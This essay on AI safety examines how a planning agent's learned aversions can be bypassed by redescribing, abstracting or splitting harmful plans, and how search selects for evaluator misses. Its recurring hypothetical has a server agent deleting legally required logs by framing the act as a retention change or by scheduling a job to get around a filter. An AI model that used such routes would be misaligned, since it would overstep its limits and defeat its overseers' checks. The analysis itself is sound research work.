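# How a planner can get harmful plans past its own learned aversions by redescribing, abstracting or dividing them

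## Planners, learned aversions and the two points where a constraint can act

Before it acts, an AI agent that plans imagines possible courses of action, predicts and compares their consequences, and chooses the one that comes out best. Developers who want the agent to avoid certain harms can apply a constraint at two points. They can check each action when the agent is about to execute it and block the bad ones, or they can train the agent to score harmful plans badly while it is still imagining them, much as most people reject the idea of stealing long before they reach a shop.

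Trained aversions of this sort can fail because they respond to how the agent thinks of a plan, and the agent can think of the same plan in many ways. It may describe a harmful plan in terms that training never marked as bad, plan with a simplified model of the world that leaves out the harm, or divide the plan into steps that each look harmless. The agent then goes ahead with a plan it would have rejected under a plainer description.

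### The parts of a planning agent

The *planner* is the part of an agent, or the activity within it, that generates candidate plans and compares them before the agent acts. To compare them, it needs a *world model*, the agent's learned means of predicting what would follow from a plan. A chess player who thinks "if I take the bishop, she takes my rook" is using one. The *plan evaluator* is whatever in the agent uses these predictions to score an imagined plan, making the agent more or less likely to choose it.

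An *aversion* is one contribution to a plan's score, a learned tendency to lower the score when the agent recognises that the plan contains a certain kind of thing, such as lying or destroying someone's property. An *action filter* is separate from the evaluator. It receives only the concrete action that the agent is about to execute, and allows or blocks it. A harmful plan that gets past the evaluator or the filter is a *miss*.

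These words name roles, which need not belong to separate components. A language model that writes out several options before it calls a tool is planning in this sense, even if nobody built a separate scorer into it.

Suppose a company asks the agent that manages its servers to clear space on a full disk before the billing run at midnight. The agent first considers deleting the old audit logs, which are large and haven't been opened for months. Its world model predicts that the disk will have room and the billing run will finish, but the accounts department will lose records it is legally required to keep. The plan evaluator scores this predicted outcome, and the free space raises the score. But if training has given the agent an aversion to destroying other people's data, and the agent recognises that this plan would destroy such data, the aversion lowers the score and so acts as a constraint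 before the agent takes any action.

The planner next considers compressing the logs and moving them to an archive server. This takes longer but loses nothing, and it scores better. The planner works out the individual commands, and the agent issues the first one. An action filter, if the company has installed one, has nothing to examine until this point. It then receives a line of text that moves a folder from one place to another. It can compare the line with a list of forbidden commands, but it has no information about the command's purpose or the alternatives the planner dropped.

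The two constraints can back each other up. If the aversion had failed, a filter that forbids deletions in the log folder would still have stopped the plan at execution, provided the agent used a command on the filter's list.

### How reinforcement could attach an aversion to a thought

People can write an action filter by hand, but an agent has to learn its aversions. The researchers who have thought most about how that learning might work have mostly modeled their ideas on the human brain.

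One such account is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, illustrates it with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the person's reward centre activates. Credit assignment, the process that strengthens whatever led up to a reward, then strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke. Repetition builds a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain mental contexts. In this account, reinforcement works on thoughts as well as movements, so a shard can influence a plan that the person is only considering.

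Shard theorists describe what happens next as bidding. When a candidate plan comes to mind, the shards it activates bid for or against it, based on what the world model predicts. In the server example, a shard that grew out of finishing tasks on time would bid for deleting the logs, and a shard that grew out of being corrected for losing people's files would bid against it. An aversion is a shard of the second type. CHAI's example concerns a reward, but it extends naturally to unpleasant outcomes, which should weaken the thoughts that led up to them. It is much less clear how many competing bids combine into one coherent plan, and Turner has conceded that the theory has a substantial gap there.

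Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, treats the brain as two interacting systems, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recounts. The learning subsystem learns during the animal's lifetime, while the steering subsystem is mostly hardwired by evolution. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation*, he follows a thought through both.

1. A "thought generator" in the learning subsystem settles on a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an idle fancy.
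2. A large set of "thought assessors", perhaps hundreds or thousands, grades it. Each assessor is a small learned predictor of one signal from the steering subsystem, and together their outputs form a scorecard.
3. The steering subsystem takes the scorecard, adds its own information about things like pain and hunger, and produces a *valence*, an overall verdict on whether the thought is good or bad.
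4. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought persists and can begin to control the muscles. If it is strongly negative, the brain discards the thought at once and the generator produces a new one.

An assessor can make a prediction from a thought alone, although what the person is sensing or doing can also inform it. When someone thinks "I'm going to eat candy right now", an assessor can predict a sweet taste before any candy is in sight. In Byrnes's example of how an assessor learns, a pattern of activity in a person's world model represents kittens shivering in cold rain. The assessor that predicts crying has access to this pattern and gradually learns from experience that it tends to come before tears. The person can then cry by imagining the kittens. An aversion can form in the same way. A child who has touched a hot stove comes to treat the thought of touching it as bad, and uses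 what he knows about the world to keep away from the stove.

Byrnes stresses that much of this comparison is sequential. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and keeps the better thought. He cites Johnson and Redish (2007), who recorded from the hippocampus of rats and found that an animal at a fork in a maze imagines one route and then the other. This is good evidence that animals compare imagined plans, but not that the assessors exist. Byrnes says that the scheme is his own belief and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on it. He also doesn't mean it to describe current language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says he expects the "brain-like" systems he has in mind to come from a paradigm change bigger than the one from recurrent networks to transformers.

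Still, two features of the scheme hold for most agents with learned aversions. First, the assessor has access to an imagined plan only through the thought that contains it, and it can respond only to patterns that experience has taught it to respond to. Second, after a rejection the generator moves on to another thought, under the same pressure to find one that scores well.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

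Suppose an agent judges X to be the best option, and its developers add a penalty that they think covers everything in X. The agent keeps searching, and its next choice may well be X′, the option most like X that escapes the penalty. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, works through an example at length.

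Imagine that programmers have managed to give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined over states of the human brain. At first all goes well. The AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers improve it and add computing power, its range of conceivable options widens, and one of the new options is to give people heroin. The programmers spot the plan in time and subtract 100 units of utility from any event that counts as the AI administering heroin to humans. Then it goes on:

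| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI administering heroin | Administering cocaine |
| Cocaine, marijuana and the rest of the list of prohibited drugs | Researching a new happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug | Building a separate system to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcibly administering heroin | Paying humans to do it |
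| Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will | An advertising campaign to make people take heroin voluntarily |
| AIs persuading humans to use drugs | Helping landladies with the garbage again |

The apparent success in the last row lasts only until the AI becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds the option of altering human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates. In every round, people dislike the best outcome the AI can reach, so they add a penalty, and the AI's behaviour looks acceptable until its options grow. The new best outcome is then roughly the old one with the smallest change that avoids the penalty.

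This is a thought experiment, so its weight depends on when we should expect the pattern. Arbital gives three conditions. First, the agent must choose actions by their consequences, or at least run a search that can find a neighbour of X with the same appeal. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. A designer who bans the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check every other square for a near-equivalent, but one who bans heroin can't check every other chemical. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they want. Chess is also a rich domain, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define which positions are won.

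Firms do something roughly similar when a government outlaws a profitable practice. Those that expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law often switch to a practice that barely complies.

Arbital's argument applies to learned aversions. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated shape, and people use the word without noticing this. The same is true of "harmful" and "dishonest". If developers teach an agent such a concept by labelling examples, the examples are unlikely to fix the boundary in every direction the agent may later search. The aversion is then a penalty whose boundary depends on which examples happened to come up in training.

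Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under the article that this is a problem only for a bad design. A system that maximises something explicit and rules out some bad solutions with ad hoc penalties seemed "totally doomed" to him anyway, and he expected reasonable people to build something else. The reply was that advanced agents, including those designed to do what an overseer would approve of, will probably end up maximising over a rich space of options whatever their designers intended. Neither side could point to a worked-out architecture. The same disagreement applies to learned aversions, where much depends on whether training adds a patch on top of a separate goal or shapes what the agent tries to do.

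### Why an aversion that reads plans looks better, and what it reads

The penalties in the happiness story cover drugs and ways of delivering them, but not the act of getting around a penalty. An aversion that responds to plans could cover that too. Suppose a filter blocks the server agent's delete command, and the agent thinks, "the filter blocks deletion, so a scheduled job can do it overnight". The evasion is explicit in the agent's reasoning, so if training has made the agent averse to circumventing its restrictions, the plan loses points for that alone, even if nobody foresaw the use of a scheduled job. The filter, however, would receive only an ordinary request to schedule a job.

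This is a large part of why researchers find the approach promising. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) expects that much of the safety we get from shaping an AI's motives will depend on AIs being something like "virtuous" or "deontological" about opportunities to go rogue, meaning that they would refuse certain conduct as such, whether or not they cared about the same long-term outcomes as people do. He admits that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, including the nearest unblocked strategy.

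The aversion responds to the representation of a plan that the planner produces, not to the plan's real consequences, which lie in the future. A *redescription* changes that representation but leaves the real consequences the same. For example, the server agent might think of its first idea as "destroying the accounts department's records" or as "setting the retention period for stale files to zero days". The logs vanish either way, but corrections for lost files may have given the agent an aversion to thoughts of destroying records but not to thoughts of retention periods.

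A formula states the problem compactly. The agent chooses a plan *p* and a description *d* to maximise

U(p) − A(d)

Here *p* is the course of action, including its actual consequences, and *d* is one of the descriptions under which the agent could think of *p*. U(p) is the plan's task value, or how well it does the agent's current task. A(d) is the strength of the aversion's response to the description, and is zero when nothing in the description triggers the aversion. The formula has no term for the harm the plan would do, so that harm affects the choice only to the extent that *d* includes it.

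Suppose, for illustration, that deleting the logs has a task value of 10 and archiving them, which is slower, has a value of 6. Archiving triggers no aversion, so it scores 6. If the planner describes deletion as destroying records, it triggers an aversion of 15 and scores −5, so the agent archives the logs. If the planner describes deletion as a change to the retention period, it triggers an aversion of only 1 and scores 9, so the agent deletes them.

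The formula also shows how this differs from the happiness story, where the AI escaped the penalty by changing *p*. It moved from heroin to cocaine to an advertising campaign, each a different thing to do in the world. An agent whose aversion depends on *d* can do that too, but it can also keep *p* the same and change only how it thinks about *p*. That second method would not work if A were a function of *p* itself.

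A real agent need not compute this formula explicitly. In Byrnes's scheme, a thought is both the plan and its description, so there is no separate description to evaluate, and in shard theory the competing bids need not combine by subtraction. The formula also does not imply that the agent is trying to deceive itself. The agent may have happened on a convenient description, and researchers disagree about whether a planner would ever look for one.

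The formula makes an important simplification by assuming that the agent knows the task value of *p* directly. A real agent has to estimate the benefits, as well as the harms, from a description. A description vague enough to hide the loss of the records may also hide the free disk space, in which case the vagueness gives the plan no advantage. The dangerous descriptions are those that show the benefit but hide the harm. "Setting the retention period to zero days" is one, because anyone who manages servers knows that it frees up space.

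## What an aversion must recognise before it responds to an imagined plan

An aversion can fail without any misleading description, because the agent never thinks of the thing it is averse to. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about how AI systems might form values, gave an example in the comments under Turner's post *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022). The post argues that an agent's values can guide it well without being right about every conceivable plan.

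Suppose a man who hates spiders decides to spend a night in a haunted house to win a bet. He doesn't imagine the night in any detail, so he doesn't think of spiders. He also rarely does this sort of thing, so experience hasn't taught him to link such plans with spiders. His aversion therefore doesn't respond to the plan, and he goes. He wakes up with a spider on his nose. Reinforcement then teaches him the link, so the next haunted-house bet puts him off from the start.

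Ruthenis lists three conditions that have to hold before the aversion can count against the plan:

1. It can recognise this plan format.
2. It can recognise the kind of spider involved, which may be an exotic one that has never triggered it before.
3. The agent has modelled the plan's consequences in enough detail to show whether there will be spiders.

The end of the story suggests a way around the third condition. After one bad night, the thought of a haunted house is enough to put the man off, even if he doesn't imagine a spider. So an aversion can respond either because the imagined plan contains the bad thing or because similar plans have ended badly before. The second way works without a detailed plan, but it requires a bad experience first, and an AI agent shouldn't have to make its worst possible mistakes to learn to avoid them.

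Another commenter, who argued from shard theory, rejected the first two conditions. On this view, the aversion only needs the current thought to activate the concept "spider", because past reinforcement tied the aversion to that concept. It doesn't matter how the plan is laid out, which species is involved, or whether the thought is a perception, a memory or a prediction. The commenter fully accepted the third condition, because an agent that doesn't think about spiders can't take them into account.

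This reply makes the aversion look more robust, but also makes it depend largely on the world model. The man's aversion extends to an exotic creature if his world model classes it as a spider, but otherwise gives him no protection. The reply also assumes that he already had a general concept of spiders when the reinforcement happened. A child frightened by one spider in one bath might have learned something much narrower.

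Another of the shard theorist's examples slightly weakens the third condition. An agent that values diamonds considers robbing a jewellery store. The word "jewellery" partly activates related concepts such as "diamond" and "expensive", so the agent's desire for diamonds responds, though less strongly than if it saw a diamond. Similarly, "haunted house" might bring cobwebs to mind, and cobwebs might faintly bring spiders to mind. Detail would then be a matter of degree, and a vague plan would provoke a weak objection that a large enough prize could outweigh.

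Each condition can fail in its own way, and the agent that needs to clear space on a server shows how:

| Condition | How it could fail on the server | Route past the aversion |
|---|---|---|
| The aversion recognises the plan's format | Training covered delete commands, but this plan changes a retention setting | Redescription |
| It recognises this kind of harm | Training covered missing files, but this plan discards an encryption key, which leaves the files in place and unreadable | Redescription, or a new plan just outside the aversion's boundary |
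| The plan is modelled in enough detail | The planner treats the disk as a number of free gigabytes and nothing else | Abstraction |

Decomposition also works by keeping the third condition from being met. The planner may have worked out every consequence, but if the evaluator scores one step at a time, the loss of the records may not appear in any single step.

If the shard theorist is right, the outcomes in the first two rows of the table depend on whether the thought activates the concept of destroying data. An agent that knows what an encryption key does has the knowledge it needs, but it still has to bring that knowledge to mind while it considers the plan. People often fail to do this. For example, most people know that old houses have spiders, but they may not think of spiders when they plan to stay in one.

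### A separate planner, or the same circuits run forward

Behind the quarrel over plan formats was a disagreement about what planning is.

Ruthenis thinks a capable agent has a general-purpose search procedure that is separate from its aversions and desires. In *Value Formation* (2022), he describes how one could arise. Training first builds simple heuristics, which recommend certain actions when some part of the world model is in a certain state. When the environment becomes too complex for fixed heuristics, training adds a search procedure. The procedure takes the world model and a problem specification (a set of features and their target values) and returns actions that bring those features as close to their targets as possible.

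The heuristics can shape the problem this search starts from, so that it only generates plans that satisfy some condition. They can disturb the search while it runs, which a person experiences as flinching away from a plan. Or they can override its result, as when someone staggers back from an immediate threat.

At first the search procedure receives only the heuristics' pushes and has no access to how they work, but Ruthenis expects it to start studying them. It can gather statistics on when each one becomes active and run imagined situations to find out how they would respond. Eventually the agent works out that one of its heuristics exists to keep it away from spiders, and records this in the world model as one of its values. It can then adopt "no spiders" as a constraint before it begins to plan, and check every plan against it. A man who did this would reason that an abandoned house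 probably has spiders and drop the bet, without his original aversion playing any part in the decision.

His other example is a boy who has learned to work hard at school. A pandemic closes the school, and he moves to a tropical island to live with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. Almost everything that used to trigger his good habits is gone, and he has new distractions, such as the sound of the ocean and video lectures he can put off indefinitely. If he has only habits, he will waste time until he forms new ones, but if he knows that he wants to work hard, he can look out for distractions from the first day and plan around them.

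The shard theorist doesn't think there is a separate planner. A language model writes by producing one token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the input and running again, and on this view planning is the same kind of process. The learned circuits respond to the current thought, and their output becomes part of the next one. A value spreads to new situations because the learning process strengthens whatever concepts were active when a thought turned out better than expected. The shard theorist accepts that an agent could learn to check its plans for spiders, but unless the agent also had an aversion to spiders, it would note that the plan involves them and carry on planning.

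Ruthenis answered with an example from Byrnes. A person who feels sick orders a cake for next week, although the thought of eating disgusts him now, because he knows he will want it by then. Ruthenis took this to show that people can plan around a desire without feeling it. But Byrnes explained the example without a separate planner. Other assessments of the same thought may outweigh the disgust, or the person may think of himself as someone with foresight, which is a different thought and gets a different score. Ruthenis admitted that he wasn't sure what mechanism would make an agent plan from a model of its own values. The two agreed that their dispute depended on how minds implement planning, which neither could settle.

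How far we can rely on an aversion depends on the answer. If Ruthenis is right, a mature agent can fix failures of the first two conditions by itself, because an explicit constraint applies to plans in any format. It can partly fix failures of the third as well, because asking "would there be spiders?" makes the planner fill in the detail it had skipped. But the agent is then acting on its own theory of what the aversion was for, and that theory may be wrong. Ruthenis expects this to cause trouble, and compares the agent to a kind person who has separate values against killing and in favour of cheering people up, combines them into utilitarianism (the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare overall), and then does extreme things with good intentions. Similarly, an agent might conclude that its aversion to destroying records was meant to keep the company running, and then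 delete the records for that purpose.

If the shard theorist is right, such replacement is less likely. The commenter doubted that many children who start out with "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon these values when they adopt a broader moral theory, and thought that values formed early should be the hardest to dislodge. But gaps in the aversion's coverage then remain until experience or association fills them. Turner quotes a similar caution from Charles Foster that an influence on decisions in one context won't necessarily become active in another where we would want it. So Ruthenis's agent would have an aversion that covers a wide range of cases but might drift from its purpose, while the shard theorist's agent would have a stable aversion that misses some cases.

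The two views may differ less in practice than they do in the argument. A language model that writes "check that no step destroys records" at the top of its plan is using an explicit constraint, even if no part of it is really a separate planner. Both commenters would expect the check to help, but they would disagree about what makes the agent obey the result.

### What human aversions to harm respond to

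Psychologists have studied a version of this question for two decades, mostly using trolley dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" dilemma, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* reports that people are much less likely to judge the push permissible.

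In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that the human brain has an automatic system that checks plans for violence and triggers an emotional alarm when it finds some. Creatures that can plan can also plan to hurt each other whenever it is useful, so an internal check of this kind would have helped our ancestors to live together. But this system is simple and follows only the chain of steps from the person's bodily movement to the goal, so it reacts only to harm on that chain. Pushing the man triggers the alarm because his body is what stops the trolley. The death of the worker on the side track doesn't trigger it, because his death is a side effect and the plan would work just as well if he weren't there.

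Greene calls this the "modular myopia" hypothesis. It matters for learned aversions because it implies that an aversion can miss a harm the person knows about. Everyone who reads the switch dilemma knows that the worker will die, and the person as a whole models the plan in full detail, which meets Ruthenis's third condition. But on Greene's account, the part of the mind that produces the aversion uses a narrower representation that leaves out side effects. He argues that a plan has one main chain of events but any number of side effects, and a quick automatic system can't follow them all.

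Greene and his colleagues also varied whether the agent uses the force of his own muscles against the victim. The approximate shares of people who approved of each action were:

| | The death is a means | The death is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal force** | Pushing the man off the bridge: 30% | Knocking him off while running to reach a switch: 80% |
| **No personal force** | Dropping him through a trapdoor with a lever: 60% | Diverting the trolley: nearly 90% |

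The difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is 50 points when the agent uses personal force and less than 30 when he doesn't. So the inspector, if there is one, responds most strongly when the agent uses harm as a means and inflicts it with personal force.

One of several problems with the hypothesis is the "loop" dilemma, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so that only the one worker's body prevents the trolley from reaching them. His death is a means of saving the five, but about 80% of Greene's participants approved of diverting the trolley. Greene answers that the harm lies on a second causal chain, which the inspector doesn't follow. This may be true, but it looks like an adjustment made to fit the case.

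In a broader test, *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, Adam Feltz and Joshua May (2017) combined 101 studies with about 24,000 participants in total. They found that people judge harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, but the size of the difference depended mainly on whether the harm involved personal contact. This fits the table above and weakens the case that the aversion responds mainly to whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

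The legal scholar John Mikhail raises a more basic objection. Greene took the idea of mapping plans into main chains and side branches from him, but Mikhail thinks the pattern comes from unconscious knowledge of moral rules, much like the legal rule against battery. Many philosophers go further and defend the distinction between means and side effects as correct. In that case, people who approve of diverting the trolley have taken the worker's death fully into account and judged it differently. Survey answers alone can't show whether people miss side effects or give them less weight.

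People can also respond to harm that isn't there. In *Simulating murder* (2012), Fiery Cushman, Kurt Gray and colleagues had participants carry out pretend violence on an experimenter, such as firing a fake gun into his face. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt. Yet vasoconstriction, a narrowing of peripheral blood vessels that accompanies stress, rose more in them than in people who watched someone else do it or who made equally strenuous movements that didn't look harmful.

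The fake gun caused more stress than other movements, so the aversion doesn't depend only on the predicted outcome. Doing the act was also more stressful than watching it, so the aversion isn't purely sympathy with a victim. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* attributes the effect to "model-free" learning, which attaches a negative value to a type of action that turned out badly before. That value remains even when the person knows that the consequences will be harmless this time. An aversion learned in this way doesn't use the world model's prediction at all. It therefore responds to the harmless fake gun, and we should expect it to fail to respond to a harmful act that doesn't resemble the actions that turned out badly before.

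The researchers measured how participants responded while holding the gun and pulling the trigger, and a response to an imagined plan may differ. In another part of the work, though, people with stronger vasoconstriction were also less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma, where they only had to imagine the act. This suggests that the two responses may be related.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

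All three of Ruthenis's conditions concern recognition. The shard theorist's remark about a check with no force behind it suggests that recognition must also affect the choice. Researchers can study recognition and its effect on choice separately in language models, because they can examine and alter the models' internal states.

Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal states largely controls whether it refuses a request. Many researchers assumed this direction also represented how harmful the request was. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, using open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

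A chat model receives each request in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. When the researchers removed these tokens and left the requests unchanged, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3. This suggested that the models form much of their decision to refuse while they process these tokens, after they have processed the request.

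The researchers then computed each model's average internal state for harmful requests it refused and for harmless requests it accepted, both at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. They compared these averages with the states for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had accepted and harmless requests it had refused. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average, in all three models and at every layer. At the end of the template, the same requests were closer to the average for accepted requests. So when a model accepted a harmful request, it had usually represented the request as harmful a few tokens earlier.

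Similarity between internal states doesn't prove that a model uses them, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the states directly. They took harmless questions, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a second question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". Pushing its internal state in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", while pushing it in the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at "No". The first result is the stronger evidence that the two directions differ, because "No" is both the right answer and a typical way to refuse. If the harmfulness direction represented only refusal, it should have produced "No" as well.

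The harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so several kinds of recognition may feed into one common response. When the researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests, the representation of harmfulness hardly changed. The training mostly altered how the models acted on it. Ordinary safety training may likewise leave recognition mostly unchanged and teach a model to act on distinctions it has already learned from text.

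This gives some support to the shard theorist's idea that an aversion attaches to a general concept, but it also shows that having the concept active isn't enough to trigger the aversion. In the earlier formula, A(d) can be close to zero even when the description includes the harm.

It is unclear how far the result applies to planning agents. The models tested are small and old by 2026 standards, and the experiments used requests typed by users, usually a sentence or two long. An agent has to recognise harm in a plan it is writing itself, perhaps over many pages, and the harm may never appear as compactly as it does in a request. If recognising harm and responding to it are separate in agents too, developers will need to know which one failed when an agent carries out a harmful plan. More varied training examples could help an agent that didn't recognise the harm, but they would help much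 less if it recognised the harm and went ahead.

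## How search selects for an aversion's mistakes

Even a well-trained aversion will miss some harmful plans. These misses matter more when the planner compares more candidates, because each one is another chance for the aversion to fail and the planner acts on whichever scores best.

### One miss among many descriptions

Suppose an aversion recognises a certain harmful plan under most descriptions but misses it under a fraction *q* of them. The planner thinks of the plan in *k* different ways, and a miss under one description makes a miss under another no more likely. The aversion then catches all *k* descriptions with probability (1 − q)^k, so the probability that at least one gets through is

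1 − (1 − q)^k

The second column of this table gives the result for a miss rate of 1%. The other two columns give results without the assumption that the errors are independent.

| Descriptions considered | Independent errors | Errors shared within groups of ten | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |

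One missed description is enough for the agent to choose a harmful plan. In the server example, the aversion might catch 99 descriptions of deleting the logs, but if it misses the hundredth, that version outscores archiving and the agent acts on it. The descriptions can also be spread across several plans, so thirty harmful plans with ten descriptions each give the aversion 300 chances to fail.

Assuming independence probably overstates the problem. An aversion that responds to "deleting the logs" will almost certainly respond to "removing the logs" and "wiping the logs", so the three phrases count as little more than one description. In the third column, each group of ten descriptions passes or fails together, which reduces the effective *k* from 100 to 10. In the last column, the aversion responds to the plan under every description or under none, so rewording makes no difference.

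If an aversion attaches to a general concept, as the shard theorist argued, different descriptions of a plan should share many of the same errors, because every description that activates "destroying data" triggers the same response. Memory could have a similar effect, since an agent that has just rejected deletion may recognise it when it is redescribed as a retention setting. But descriptions that have little in common are the least likely to share errors, and a planner that approaches a problem from several directions will produce some descriptions like that.

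An ordinary test, which uses one description of each plan, wouldn't reveal which column an agent is in, because the measured miss rate would be 1% in all three cases. To estimate the effective *k*, developers would have to write many dissimilar descriptions of each plan and check whether the misses cluster in a few plans or occur across all of them.

### The optimizer's curse

Most evaluators give a graded score, and their errors go in both directions. These errors don't cancel out when the option with the highest score is chosen, because that choice favours options the evaluator has overrated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

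Their simplest example has three options, each worth zero. The decision-maker's estimates are right on average, but each contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the top option expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. With ten options, the average overestimate rises to 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the distribution behind these numbers. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate falls below a value v, then all *n* independent estimates fall below it with probability F(v)^n. This generalizes the earlier formula, with F(v) replacing the aversion's 99% chance of catching each description. The average maximum works out to about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000, so the overrating keeps growing with the number of candidates, but ever more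 slowly.

The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is really best, and its true value is no higher. So the evaluator overrates the highest-rated option by at least as much as it overrates the best one. If the estimates are right on average, the overrating of the best option averages zero, so the overrating of the highest-rated option averages zero or more.

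Smith and Winkler found that the curse weakens when the options differ in true value. They gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the errors the same. Their original figures for this case came from a faulty simulation, but in the correction they published the following year, the average overrating falls from 0.85 when Δ is 0 to 0.54 when Δ is 1 and 0.07 when Δ is 3. A clearly superior option usually wins on its merits. Positively correlated errors also weaken the curse, just as shared errors reduce the effective *k*. A mistake that raises every estimate by the same amount doesn't change which option comes first.

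The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, that the chosen option can fall short of expectations without being a bad choice. If ten options are equally good, picking the most overrated one leads only to some disappointment. Searching for a high score becomes dangerous only when the overrated options tend to be the harmful ones.

### When the harmful plan wins

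An aversion's misses create this tendency. A harmful plan that the aversion misses escapes a penalty, whereas a harmless plan wouldn't have triggered the aversion anyway. Only harmful plans can therefore benefit from these errors, unlike in Smith and Winkler's example, where the errors are spread evenly over the candidates.

Whether the planner chooses a harmful plan that the aversion misses depends on the plan's task value. The planner deleted the logs whenever the aversion missed the deletion, because deleting them had a higher task value than archiving them. If deletion had the lower value, perhaps because the logs were small, the planner would archive them even if the aversion missed every description of deletion. So misses matter most when harmful plans tend to have higher task value.

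Harmful plans often have higher task value than harmless ones, because many harms result from skipping something that takes time or effort. An agent can finish sooner if it doesn't make a backup, ask permission or run the safety test. Developers are also most likely to train an aversion to harmful conduct that would help with the agent's task, since the agent has little reason to do harm otherwise. Of the harmful plans that get past the aversion, the planner prefers the one with the highest task value. If the task is to free space and more destructive plans free more of it, the planner will prefer the most destructive of these.

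This can all happen without the agent wanting to get around its aversion. In *blind selection*, the planner compares candidates and the misses come out on top because they score well, although nothing in the agent is looking for them. In *aimed search*, the planner models the evaluator or filter and looks for inputs that it will misjudge. An agent that thinks "'retention period' won't put me off as much as 'delete'" is doing aimed search.

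The arithmetic so far assumes only blind selection. Aimed search would raise the miss rate *q*, because the planner would start with the descriptions most likely to pass and could then find a miss within a few attempts. Unlike blind selection, aimed search requires the agent to have some model of its evaluator and a reason to exploit it. A grader-optimizer, an agent whose actual goal is a high score, would have such a reason.

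### Best-of-n selection against a learned reward model

Researchers have measured blind selection most thoroughly in language models. A *reward model* is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model generates *n* answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Here the language model corresponds to the planner and the reward model to the evaluator.

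The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they selected answers by their proxy scores and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

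As *n* increased, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the answers from the model's usual output. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as *n* increases. The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and selection beyond that point makes the answers worse. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before the gold score fell.

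Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the gap between the scores. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, and the gold score rises by less than the proxy score. This effect, the optimizer's curse, can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. An aversion learned from delete commands has a similar problem when it is applied to a retention setting.

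They also stress that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The decline they measured therefore came from blind selection.

A decline may begin with far fewer candidates than these experiments used. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. With those labels, best-of-*n* made answers worse once *n* exceeded 16. But a decline isn't certain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses best-of-*n* and several related methods mathematically and describes four ways true reward could change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

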